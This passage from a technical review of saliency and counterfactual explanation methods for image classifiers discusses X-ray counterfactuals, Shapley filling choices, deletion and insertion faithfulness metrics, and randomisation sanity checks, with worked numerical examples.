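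Mertes and colleagues then compared their counterfactual images with LIME and LRP maps in a study of 118 people, only eight of whom had any healthcare experience. Each person saw one type of explanation for 12 X-rays and predicted the classifier's output for each. A slider faded the X-ray into its counterfactual or its heatmap. The classifier was wrong on half of the X-rays, so knowing the right diagnosis was not enough to predict its output.

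People shown counterfactuals predicted the classifier's answers better than people shown either heatmap, by about 1.5 standard deviations. They also described its reasoning more accurately, more often mentioning cloudiness in the lungs, while people shown heatmaps tended to name places, such as the spine or the abdomen. The counterfactual group was more satisfied with the explanations. It also trusted the classifier more than the LRP group did, but not significantly more than the LIME group did.

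However, the prediction task favoured counterfactuals. The edit always moves towards the opposite class, so someone who sees haze appear can infer that the classifier had called the X-ray healthy, even without knowing why. The written descriptions are better evidence of understanding, and on these the advantage of counterfactuals was smaller, at 0.85 standard deviations over LRP and 0.66 over LIME.

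The results may not carry over to doctors. Mertes and colleagues made the edits strong so that lay people could see them, and warn that experts might find them exaggerated. They also expect the method to work best for diseases that change the texture of an image, as pneumonia does. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* adds that subtle anatomical details in medical images are hard to edit realistically, and that unrealistic edits can mislead.

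Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, object that a separately trained generator need not follow the classifier's own boundary between classes. Their method, Mirror-CFE, starts from the features in the classifier's last layer, where the boundary between two classes is flat. If z is the list of feature values, d its signed distance from the boundary and w a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, the method computes

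z_k = z − 2k·d·w, for k between 0 and 1

At k = ½ the two classes are equally likely, and at k = 1 their probabilities have swapped. A generator turns each z_k into an image, so a doctor could watch an X-ray change gradually as the classifier's prediction changes.

The method still needs a generator to turn features into pixels, and a generator can meet its training objective without producing useful images. When Chowdhury and colleagues rewarded theirs simply for staying close to the original image, it learned to change the classifier's answer with noise that a person could not see. The resulting images met every requirement for a counterfactual except realism, but explained nothing about the classifier's decision. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced that reward with one that keeps distances between images proportional to distances between features.

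### Cost, training bias and rare diseases

Inpainting makes perturbation methods slower because the generator has to run for every mask. In Lindl and colleagues' tests, a map took about 4 seconds with LIME, 9 with LIME-G and 12 with LILI. Diffusion models can take far longer. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite five days for 50,000 images on one powerful processor, or about 9 seconds per image. At that speed, the 1,000 copies for one LIME map would take 2.4 hours. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues recommend using such edits only for checks before release and for investigating failures, though they expect faster models to need much less time.

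A generator's training data also affects how it fills masked regions. If most of its training X-rays came from one hospital, it may add that hospital's markers to images from other hospitals. The classifier's response to the filling then partly reflects the generator's training data, and readers can't tell this from the saliency map.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are limited by how well the generator can predict what belongs in the gap. They worked with everyday photographs, but the same limit should apply to scans, and it is a particular concern for rare diseases. A generator trained on few cases of a rare lung disease will probably fill a gap in a diseased area with healthy tissue or a more common abnormality. If half of the lesion remains visible, the result may be a combination that no patient has, and the classifier's score for it may be arbitrary. Counterfactual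 images have the same problem, because a generator cannot produce a convincing example of a disease that barely appears in its training data.

### Regions that always change together

Even a perfect generator causes a problem when two regions carry the same information. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two features, A and B, which are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The model outputs A and ignores B. On an X-ray, A could be a marker that the classifier has learned to use, and B a printed label that the hospital always adds with it.

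In the image to be explained, A and B are both 1, so the score is 1. If someone hides A, a perfect generator fills it back in as 1 because B is 1, and the score does not change. Hiding B does not change the score either, so an occlusion map made with this generator highlights neither location. The developer would miss the marker even though it alone determines the score. Expanding the mask would not help, because B may be on the other side of the image.

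Shapley values also consider the case in which both regions are hidden. The table compares conditional filling, which takes the visible region into account, with filling every hidden region with its mean value of 0.5:

| Visible regions | Score with conditional filling | Score with mean filling |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **A only** | 1 | 1 |
| **B only** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **A and B** | 1 | 1 |

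With both hidden, conditional filling draws two zeros half the time and two ones half the time, so the average score is 0.5. The methods differ only when B alone is visible. Averaged over the two orders in which the regions can appear, A gets:

conditional filling: φ_A = ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

mean filling: φ_A = ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5

For B, the same calculation gives ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25 with conditional filling and ½ × [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0 with mean filling. The two regions' values add up to 0.5 with either method, but conditional filling assigns half of that total to B, which the model never uses.

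### The dispute over conditional filling

Janzing and colleagues regard this as an error. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output and ask what happens to the output when someone sets an input by hand. Setting B has no effect, so B should get 0, even though A and B always match in the world. They would fill hidden features with values drawn from the data without regard to the visible ones, which gives the same result as mean filling in this example.

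Lundberg and Lee, who developed SHAP, defined its values with conditional averages and used unconditional ones as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue in response that the unconditional averages are the right choice, and that replacing them with better estimates of the conditional averages would make SHAP worse.

Frye and colleagues defend conditional filling. They object mainly that unconditional filling feeds the model combinations that never occur, such as A = 0 with B = 1, for which the model's output may be arbitrary. They tested this on artificial data with a known answer. Each normal case had 20 readings, all near 0 or all near 1, and in each outlier the first five readings were near the opposite value. A correct explanation of why a case is an outlier should rank those five highest. With unconditional filling, a quarter of the explanations failed to do so at very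 low noise, and two-thirds at the highest noise level. Far fewer failed with conditional filling.

This shows that unrealistic combinations can ruin an explanation even when the model is perfectly accurate, as it was here. But Frye and colleagues had written the rule that generated the data, so they could draw fillings from the exact probabilities, which an inpainter for X-rays has to estimate.

In their second experiment, on hidden discrimination, they trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it so that changing the entry for sex had little effect on the prediction. The two networks still made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, presumably because other entries reveal a person's sex. With unconditional filling, sex had zero importance in the adjusted network, whereas conditional filling gave similar explanations for both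 networks.

Conditional explanations depend only on how a model behaves on realistic data, so two models that always agree on such data get the same explanation. This also protects the explanations against the trick of Slack and colleagues, because a detector cannot tell altered inputs from real ones if the fillings are realistic.

The same property is a drawback in the marker example. A classifier that uses A and one that uses B agree on every X-ray from this hospital, so conditional filling gives them identical maps. If the hospital changes its marker but keeps the printed label, only the classifier that uses A will fail. A developer who wants to prevent that needs to know which region the classifier uses. An auditor who suspects discrimination may care more about whether information about sex affects the decision at all, whichever region it comes from.

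*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the two positions in terms from a 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues, calling unconditional values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, using knowledge of what causes what in the world. If B causes A, setting B to 1 also makes A equal to 1, and each gets 0.25. If A causes B, or if something else causes both, setting B leaves A unchanged, so A gets 0.5 and B gets 0. The marker and the label have a common cause, the hospital, so this approach gives the same result as that of Janzing and colleagues here.

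Researchers still disagree about how to fill hidden features. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent versions of the widely used TreeSHAP software default to unconditional filling, but recommends conditional filling for finding out which features carry information about a prediction. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a version that fills each hidden feature independently as the clearest, even though it produces the least realistic inputs.

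Sarpong and Commey point out that the two kinds of filling agree in general only when the features are independent. For a suspected shortcut, a developer can sometimes make them independent by collecting X-rays that have the marker without the label and others that have the label without the marker. Because these are real images, the classifier's scores on them show whether it uses the marker or the evidence for the label, without any filling.

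## Testing faithfulness by deleting and inserting pixels

Collecting real X-rays that separate two cues takes time, and a developer must first suspect those cues. Most researchers instead test a saliency map on the image it explains. They remove pixels in the order the map ranks them and record the class score as they go. If the map is faithful, removing its top-ranked pixels should lower the score quickly.

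### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels, or small patches of pixels, from most to least important according to the map.
2. Replace the top-ranked ones, often 1% of the image at a time, and run the classifier again.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the original image remains.
4. Plot the class score against the share of the image removed, and compute the area under the curve.

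If Sₖ is the score after k of n steps, the area is

deletion area = (1/n) × Σₖ ½(Sₖ₋₁ + Sₖ)

The area under the curve is the curve's average height. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, that a smaller area means the map has better identified the relevant features.

An insertion test starts from an image in which every pixel has been replaced and restores the original pixels, most important first. A faithful map should make the score rise quickly, so a larger area under the score curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues popularised the deletion and insertion tests in their paper on RISE.

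We can illustrate the tests by dividing the X-ray from the invented hospital into ten equal regions, one of which contains the marker, and assuming that the replacement removes a region without side effects. The score is 0.94 while the marker is visible and 0.08 once it is gone. The corner map ranks the marker's region first, and the lung map ranks it eighth.

| | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
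|---|---|---|
| **Corner map** | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| **Lung map** | 0.73 | 0.30 |

Both tests identify the corner map as the faithful one, and neither needs anyone to say where the disease is.

Restoring pixels from most to least important produces the same images as removing them from least to most important, in reverse order, provided that both tests replace missing pixels with the same values. Many papers therefore describe the tests as two removal orders, most important first and least important first. In practice, the two tests usually use different replacements. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), which trains a network to produce maps that score well on these tests, follows the common convention of setting deleted pixels to zero but starting insertion from a blurred image.

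The area under the curve can also hide the curve's shape. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports an experiment in which removing pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients lowered the score by far the fastest at first, but the curve then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that mislead a network. The score may therefore have dropped early because removing these scattered pixels misled the network, rather than because they held its main evidence.

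### Replacement values and linear models

The value that replaces deleted pixels can determine which saliency map does better in a deletion test, even for a classifier with only two input pixels. For example, a classifier with score S = 3·I₁ + 1·I₂ gives 1.6 for an image with I₁ = 0.2 and I₂ = 1. The plain gradient ranks pixel 1 first (3 against 1), while gradient times input ranks pixel 2 first (1 against 0.6). The table shows the score after zero, one and two deletions.

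| Replacement | Pixel 2 first (gradient times input) | Pixel 1 first (gradient) |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.6, 0.6, 0 (area 0.70) | 1.6, 1.0, 0 (area 0.90) |
| **−1** | 1.6, −0.4, −4 (area −0.80) | 1.6, −2.0, −4 (area −1.60) |

Gradient times input performs better than the plain gradient when pixels are replaced with 0, but worse when they are replaced with −1. Both values are ordinary choices. In software that centres pixel values on average brightness, 0 is mid-grey and −1 is a dark shade.

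Replacing pixel i with the value r lowers the score by wᵢ × (Iᵢ − r), where wᵢ is the pixel's weight. With r = 0, this is gradient times input. As r moves further below the pixel values, the differences Iᵢ − r become proportionally more alike, so the order of the pixels depends more on their weights. In this example, the best-scoring map changes at r = −0.2. Integrated Gradients would score best with both replacement values if its reference image used the same value as the test. A good deletion score may therefore show only that the map and the test use the same replacement value.

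In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied linear models of any size. They proved that when deleted pixels are set to 0, the best possible deletion ranking is that of gradient times input, which Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE share. They then considered a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each "removed" pixel. On average, this changes the score by half the pixel's weight, whatever the pixel's brightness, and they concluded that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best under this test. Strictly, this conclusion requires subtracting the noise, because adding it brightens pixels and so raises the score wherever the weight is positive. In either case, the average change doesn't depend on the pixel's original brightness, and the same reasoning applies to insertion.

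### Rankings of methods on a deep network

Picard and colleagues also ran the tests on a ResNet-50, with more than 15 saliency methods and over 2,000 photographs. They tried 11 replacements for the pixels, including random noise, single values such as zero or the mean, shuffled or averaged neighbouring pixels, and versions of the image that kept only some of its spatial frequencies. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed considerably with the replacement, so a developer could probably find a replacement that ranked a chosen method first.

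Insertion rankings were much more stable on this network, but Picard and colleagues do not take this as a sign of quality. They measured how far off-distribution each altered image was by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the nearest training image. On average, steps with off-distribution images contributed 80% of the insertion score but only 20% of the deletion score. An insertion test begins with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, so the map that brings the image back on-distribution in the fewest steps scores highest. Different replacement pixels may therefore give similar rankings because the tests all measure how the network handles off-distribution images. On a vision transformer, the insertion rankings were slightly unstable too.

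Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove the information in a region while keeping the image similar to those the network was trained on. None of the usual replacements did both. The more information a replacement removed, the less the image resembled the training images. Most also carried information of their own, since the network classified even images made entirely of replacement pixels with high confidence.

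Picard and colleagues argue that inpainting does not solve the problem either. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, but an inpainter fills the missing snow with more snow, so the score stays high and the map fails the test. When the test later removes the dog, the inpainter may fill that gap with snow as well, which adds evidence for a husky. The same problem arose when LaMa redrew the rose hips from their leftover edges, but there it affected the map rather than the test. Picard and colleagues support their argument with individual images and do not measure how often inpainting distorts the test. They conclude that the replacement should not depend on the image.

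Their own proposal does depend on the network. They search for an image x* that leaves the network's second-to-last layer silent:

x* = the image that minimises |z(x)|², where z(x) is the list of activations entering the last layer

The search fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and changes only the phases, which determine where the light and dark bands fall. If every activation reaches zero, the class scores equal the last layer's constant terms. The resulting images vary greatly between networks, so an image that is "empty" for one classifier may not be empty for another.

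This replacement balanced removing information and staying on-distribution better than the others did. The search itself partly produced that result, because it had pushed the network's activations towards zero and both measures depend on the network's activations or outputs. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may also miss the best image. A region of x* pasted into an X-ray still has a visible outline.

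### A breast MRI classifier

The same problem arises with medical images. Poolpol and colleagues, who compared class-specific and class-agnostic maps on a breast MRI transformer, also varied the replacement. They tested seven saliency methods on 116 scans from a dataset of 1,022, each showing one breast and labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The table gives deletion areas for three of the methods and for removing patches in random order.

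| | Black | Scan's lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random order** | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| **Gradient-weighted rollout** | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| **Grad-CAM** | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| **HiResCAM** | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best map barely beats random order, at 0.346 against 0.355, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, which leaves the patches out of the transformer's calculation, the best maps score 0.336 against 0.512 for random order. Someone who ran only the test with black patches would probably conclude that none of the maps was any good.

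The random row's area of 0.355 suggests why. It is close to one-third, the average that three classes would get if the network's output did not depend on the scan. Covering almost any patches with black seems to have destroyed the prediction, so a good map could not do better than a bad one. The black was ten standard deviations below the average intensity and darker than anything in the test scans. Filling patches with the scan's own lowest intensity instead separated the maps from random order nearly as well as attention masking did.

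Poolpol and colleagues called attention masking the most principled way to remove a patch and used it for the rest of their tests. However, it hardly reduced the missingness bias of the brain-scan transformer that Sridhar and colleagues studied. A wide gap between the scores of good maps and those of a random order shows that a test can distinguish the two, but not that it ranks the good maps correctly.

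Small choices also decided which of the two leading methods, gradient-weighted rollout and Grad-CAM, came first. They tied on the full deletion curve with attention masking. Over the first 30% of the patches, gradient-weighted rollout did better (0.110 against 0.117), while Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621). A doctor looks mainly at the hottest part of a map, so the first 30% may matter more than the whole curve.

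Attention maps are at a disadvantage in a deletion test, since it follows the score of one class. The next table therefore also covers the versions of the gradient-based maps averaged over the three classes, which use absolute gradients so that evidence for one class does not cancel evidence against another. Lower areas are better:

| | Map for one class | Map without class information |
|---|---|---|
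| **Grad-CAM** | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| **Gradient-weighted rollout** | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| **HiResCAM** | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| **Last-layer attention** | – | 0.407 |
| **Attention rollout** | – | 0.413 |

Without class information, gradient-weighted rollout does about as well as the attention maps, and Grad-CAM does worse. Some of the drop may come from the averaging used to remove class information, which Poolpol and colleagues do not claim is the best way to do it. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the ranking of methods may differ for a more accurate one.

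### Contrastive metrics

Even a map for one class may not answer the question that its user has in mind. A doctor who sees the word "malignant" may already know that there is a lesion and want to know why the classifier did not call it benign. Suppose the classifier gives a scan scores of 0.70 for malignant, 0.25 for benign and 0.05 for no lesion, and two maps mark different regions:

| Region removed | Malignant | Benign | No lesion |
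|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole lesion** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| **Jagged edge of the lesion** | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Removing the whole lesion lowers the malignant score more than removing only its edge, so the map of the whole lesion scores better on an ordinary deletion test. But the map of the edge explains the classifier's choice between malignant and benign, because removing the edge reverses that choice.

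Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, classify such questions in two ways. A question can concern one class ("why a husky?") or a comparison ("why a husky and not a shih-tzu?"), and it can concern a single class or a group such as all dogs. They proposed four deletion metrics for the questions that ordinary deletion leaves out. For a map that is meant to show why the classifier chose class B over class A, the metric is

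CCS = area under the curve of S_A − S_B as the marked pixels are removed

CCS stands for contrastive contrastivity score, and higher is better. In the example, where A is benign and B is malignant, removing the edge gives 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, while removing the whole lesion gives 0.

The other three metrics extend the idea to groups of classes. To test a map for "why a car?", the metric averages the fall in the scores of all the car classes. For "why a car and not a truck?", it averages the fall in the car scores and the rise in the truck scores. For "why a sports car and not another car?", it averages the fall in the "sports car" score and the rise in the scores of the other cars.

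Elisha and colleagues applied the metrics to ten combinations of saliency methods and network types. On a ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs, the ranking of the five methods under CCS differed from their ranking under ordinary deletion by only two swaps between neighbours. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which several of the same researchers had developed, came first on both. The case for contrastive metrics therefore depends more on the reasoning behind them than on these results.

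The metrics also have the replacement problem, because they black out pixels. Elisha and colleagues report that blur, noise and other replacements gave the same overall trends. This seems to conflict with Picard and colleagues' results, but they compared fewer methods on each network, and the overall trend can stay the same while individual ranks change.

### Retraining after removal

One proposed repair is to make the altered images familiar to the classifier. Hooker and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 as RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR:

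1. Compute a saliency map for every image in the dataset.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels in each image, for example the top 30%.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on altered test images, and repeat with other percentages.

If accuracy falls sharply, the pixels that the map ranked as important carried information about the class. The fall cannot come from the black squares being unfamiliar, because the new classifier was trained on images that contained them. When Hooker and colleagues ran this test, several popular methods did little better than a random ranking of pixels.

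ROAR takes a lot of computing time, because each method and each percentage needs a newly trained network. It gives one result for a method on a whole dataset, so it cannot test the map for a particular patient. It also tests a different classifier from the one the maps explain. In the invented hospital, a faithful map marks the corner of every X-ray. Once the markers are gone, a new network can learn to recognise pneumonia from the lungs, so its accuracy may hardly fall and the faithful map then gets a poor result.

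*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports another flaw, which is that the new classifier can learn the class from the shape of the removed region. In their example, the classifier has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the test blacks out the left side of some images and the right side of others. The new classifier can use the position of the black area to get the right answer, so its accuracy stays high and the good map fails the test.

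They describe the leak with mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing X reveals about Y. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is the information that the new classifier can use, which largely determines its accuracy. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test is supposed to measure. I(M; C) is the information about the class that leaks through the shape of the mask. The last term offsets this leak if the mask is hard to recognise in the altered image. With a single fill colour, the mask is easy to see, so the last term is zero and the left side includes the whole leak.

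The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the black-and-white masks for images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. With masks from one saliency method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

### Filling pixels from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues' remedy is to make the mask hard to see. Their test, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little random noise:

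filled pixel = (1/6) × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) + noise

If the direct neighbours all have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 before the noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values depend on one another, so the software solves all the equations together. The noise prevents a network from detecting filled pixels by checking whether they are exact averages.

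The new filling made the two removal orders agree much more closely. Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods twice, first by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first, and computed the rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. With retraining, the correlation rose from −0.01 with a fixed fill colour to 0.61 with the new filling. One smoothed version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the other with the fixed colour, but the best in both with the new filling.

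ROAD also skips the retraining. With the new way of filling in removed pixels, rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other, so Rong and colleagues consider retraining unnecessary. Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses the test, applying it to three ImageNet classifiers and reporting the scores for both removal orders and the gap between them.

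A correlation of about 0.6 still leaves a lot of disagreement. Rong and colleagues point out that full agreement may not be desirable, because a method could be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being good at finding the most important ones. Averaging neighbours works best for small gaps. In the middle of a large hazy area on an X-ray, the neighbours are hazy too, so the filling will probably restore the haze. Closer agreement means the test is more consistent, but its ranking could still be wrong.

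### Combining both removal orders

Another repair accepts that the orders disagree and uses both. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, give this example of three methods ranked from best to worst:

| Filling | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| **Content from random training images** | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
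| **Diffusion inpainting** | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient |

Integrated Gradients comes first in two of the four tests and last in the other two.

Blücher and colleagues trace much of this to the curve for random removal, which shows how harsh a replacement is. With a harsh replacement, the score drops sharply whichever pixels are removed, as it did with black patches on the breast scans. Removing the pixels a good map ranks as most important then lowers the score only a little faster than random removal, but removing the least important first can keep it much higher. With a gentle replacement, the opposite is true. In their experiments, the type of replacement affected the random curve much more than the network or the number and shape of the regions did. The network still mattered, as a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe confidently recognised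 images largely covered with flat patches, while the standard version did not.

Their solution is the symmetric relevance gain:

SRG = area with least important first − area with most important first

The random curve lies between these two curves for a good map. SRG adds the gaps above and below the random curve, so the height of that curve cancels out. For the breast scans with attention masking, the area under the insertion curve can serve as the area for deleting the least important pixels first. Grad-CAM then has an SRG of 0.637 − 0.336 = 0.301, compared with 0.166 for HiResCAM and −0.007 for random order. The only extra computation is a second curve for each image.

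Blücher and colleagues report consistent rankings for 40 combinations of filling, region and network. When Picard and colleagues computed SRG for 12 methods and 10 replacements, the rankings still varied. They suspect that the earlier study did not include replacements that remove enough information.

The two-pixel example also shows that SRG cannot remove every effect of the replacement. With a replacement of 0, gradient times input has an SRG of 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 and the plain gradient has −0.20. With −1, gradient times input has −0.80 and the plain gradient has −0.80 − (−1.60) = 0.80. SRG corrects for how harsh a replacement is overall, but no combination of removal orders can correct for how much the replacement changes each pixel.

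### Deletion on gigapixel slides

Very large images need smaller steps. Pathologists examine scanned tissue slides that can have more than 5 billion pixels, and a small tumour may occupy less than 0.01% of one. If each step removes 1% of the pixels, the first step removes 50 million from a 5-billion-pixel slide, while a tumour covering 0.01% has only 500,000. That step would delete the whole tumour even if a map had ranked 49 million irrelevant pixels above it, so a precise map and a vague one could get nearly the same score.

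In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) space the steps logarithmically on large images, for example at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. On whole slides, they remove between 0.1 and 10% of the tissue patches, starting with the highest-ranked, and average the tumour score along the curve. On slides that the classifier had correctly labelled as tumour, their method averaged 0.03 lower than occlusion, 0.05 lower than RISE and 0.06 lower than a Shapley-based search. Grad-CAM, which needs access to the network's internals, scored lower still.

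With this repair, a map gets no credit for ranking the remaining 90% of the tissue correctly, and the evaluator has to choose where the steps begin and end. The repair suits a slide with one small tumour, but if the evidence is spread across the tissue, the important part of the curve may lie beyond the last step.

### Statistical reliability

Even with a fixed replacement and removal order, a score is useful for choosing a method only if it gives similar answers on new images. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested this with tools that psychologists use to check questionnaires. They treated each image as a judge who ranks the saliency methods, and measured the agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha:

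α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Values below about 0.65 often count as unreliable.

They compared four saliency methods on a small network and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels. They also included an edge detector, which outlines shapes in an image without using the network. The highest alpha for any metric was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, so the method with the best average score was often not the best for a particular image. Part of this variation may be real, since one method can suit some images better than others. But a hospital that picks a method by its average score still has little assurance about an individual patient's map.

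The ranking of the methods also reversed when the test removed the least important pixels first instead of the most important. The edge detector was then among the best, because it gives low importance to flat areas such as sky, and replacing those with the average colour removes little that the network uses. An edge detector's map doesn't depend on the classifier and so cannot be faithful to it, which makes its high score strong evidence against relying on this test alone.

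Different metrics agreed poorly even on maps from a single saliency method. One alternative to deletion changes pixels one at a time and correlates each change in the classifier's score with the pixel's value in the map. Across images, its results correlated with those of ordinary deletion at 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the saliency method. Deletion scores obtained with random replacement colours correlated at 0.57 to 0.77 with those obtained with the average colour. Tomsett and colleagues studied one network and one dataset, and present their results as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. They recommend repeating the checks on one's own model and data.

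Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, measured agreement for metrics that need no replacement pixels. They arranged four photographs in a square mosaic, two from the class to be explained and two from other classes, and measured how much of the map's positive importance fell on the two from that class. For methods that also give negative values, they checked whether the evidence against the class fell on the other two. On mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, agreement (alpha) was between 0.49 and 0.85 for a ResNet-50, depending on the metric, and mostly lower for a VGG11.

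These metrics are more consistent than those Tomsett and colleagues tested, but they rely on the assumption that the network finds its evidence for a class in the photographs of that class. They do not measure which part of a photograph it uses. As Fresz and colleagues point out, a map that marked a single pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score. The best method also varied from metric to metric, and no method did well on all of them. Fresz and colleagues conclude that choosing a saliency method requires more than one metric, computed for the network and dataset in question.

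## Testing faithfulness by altering the model or planting a known answer

Deletion tests alter the image but not the classifier. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiments, an edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier, was among the best methods on one such test. Researchers can detect such a method by altering the classifier and checking whether the map changes. They can also build a task with a known answer, or look inside the network during an insertion test.

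### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two randomisation tests. One scrambles what the network has learned:

1. Compute the saliency map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until every weight is random.
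4. At each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

A fully scrambled network has learned nothing, so a map that looks the same for it and for the trained network can't explain what the trained network learned.

The other test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. The new network memorises the wrong labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on its training images, but does no better than guessing on new ones. The invented hospital would assign the label "pneumonia" to its X-rays at random. If the map still highlighted the same patch of lung, it would not show anything about how X-rays relate to diagnoses.

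The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, which produces crisp maps that resemble the output of an edge detector. These maps barely changed however many layers the researchers scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM maps, also failed.

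For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the values. In maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after they scrambled many layers. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar when they ignored the signs, but when they kept them, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, which copies the bird into the map whatever the network's weights are. A doctor whose software displays only absolute values could therefore see much the same map for a trained network and a scrambled one.

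Sarpong and Commey call the two tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task. Researchers also dispute whether failing the tests proves that a method is unfaithful.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make a good method fail a sanity check. Handwritten digits are a common test case. A map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a map for a network with random weights may well highlight it too, because the picture contains nothing else. The two maps then match even if the method depends on the weights.

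They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to rely on different parts of the image than a network with random weights. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell these from whole digits. In another, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one. The plain gradient did the same, so this version of the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

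This shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to the weights. But the original warning still holds when one object fills the picture, as in the original images. A sensible-looking map is then no evidence that the network has learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test compares maps. A common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical maps. For a patch at the same place in maps A and B, it is

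SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Suppose both patches have a variance of 0.04 and C₂ is 0.0009. If the maps share half of their variation (σ_AB = 0.02), the second factor is 0.51. If both maps are pure noise, the covariance is about 0 and the factor is 0.01. Low similarity counts as success in a randomisation test, so a method that returns random speckle gets an almost perfect result. This may be part of why the plain gradient, which is noisy, does so well.

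Whether a method passes can also depend on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing, but in their test on a large photograph classifier, its SSIM values were close to those of Guided Backpropagation.

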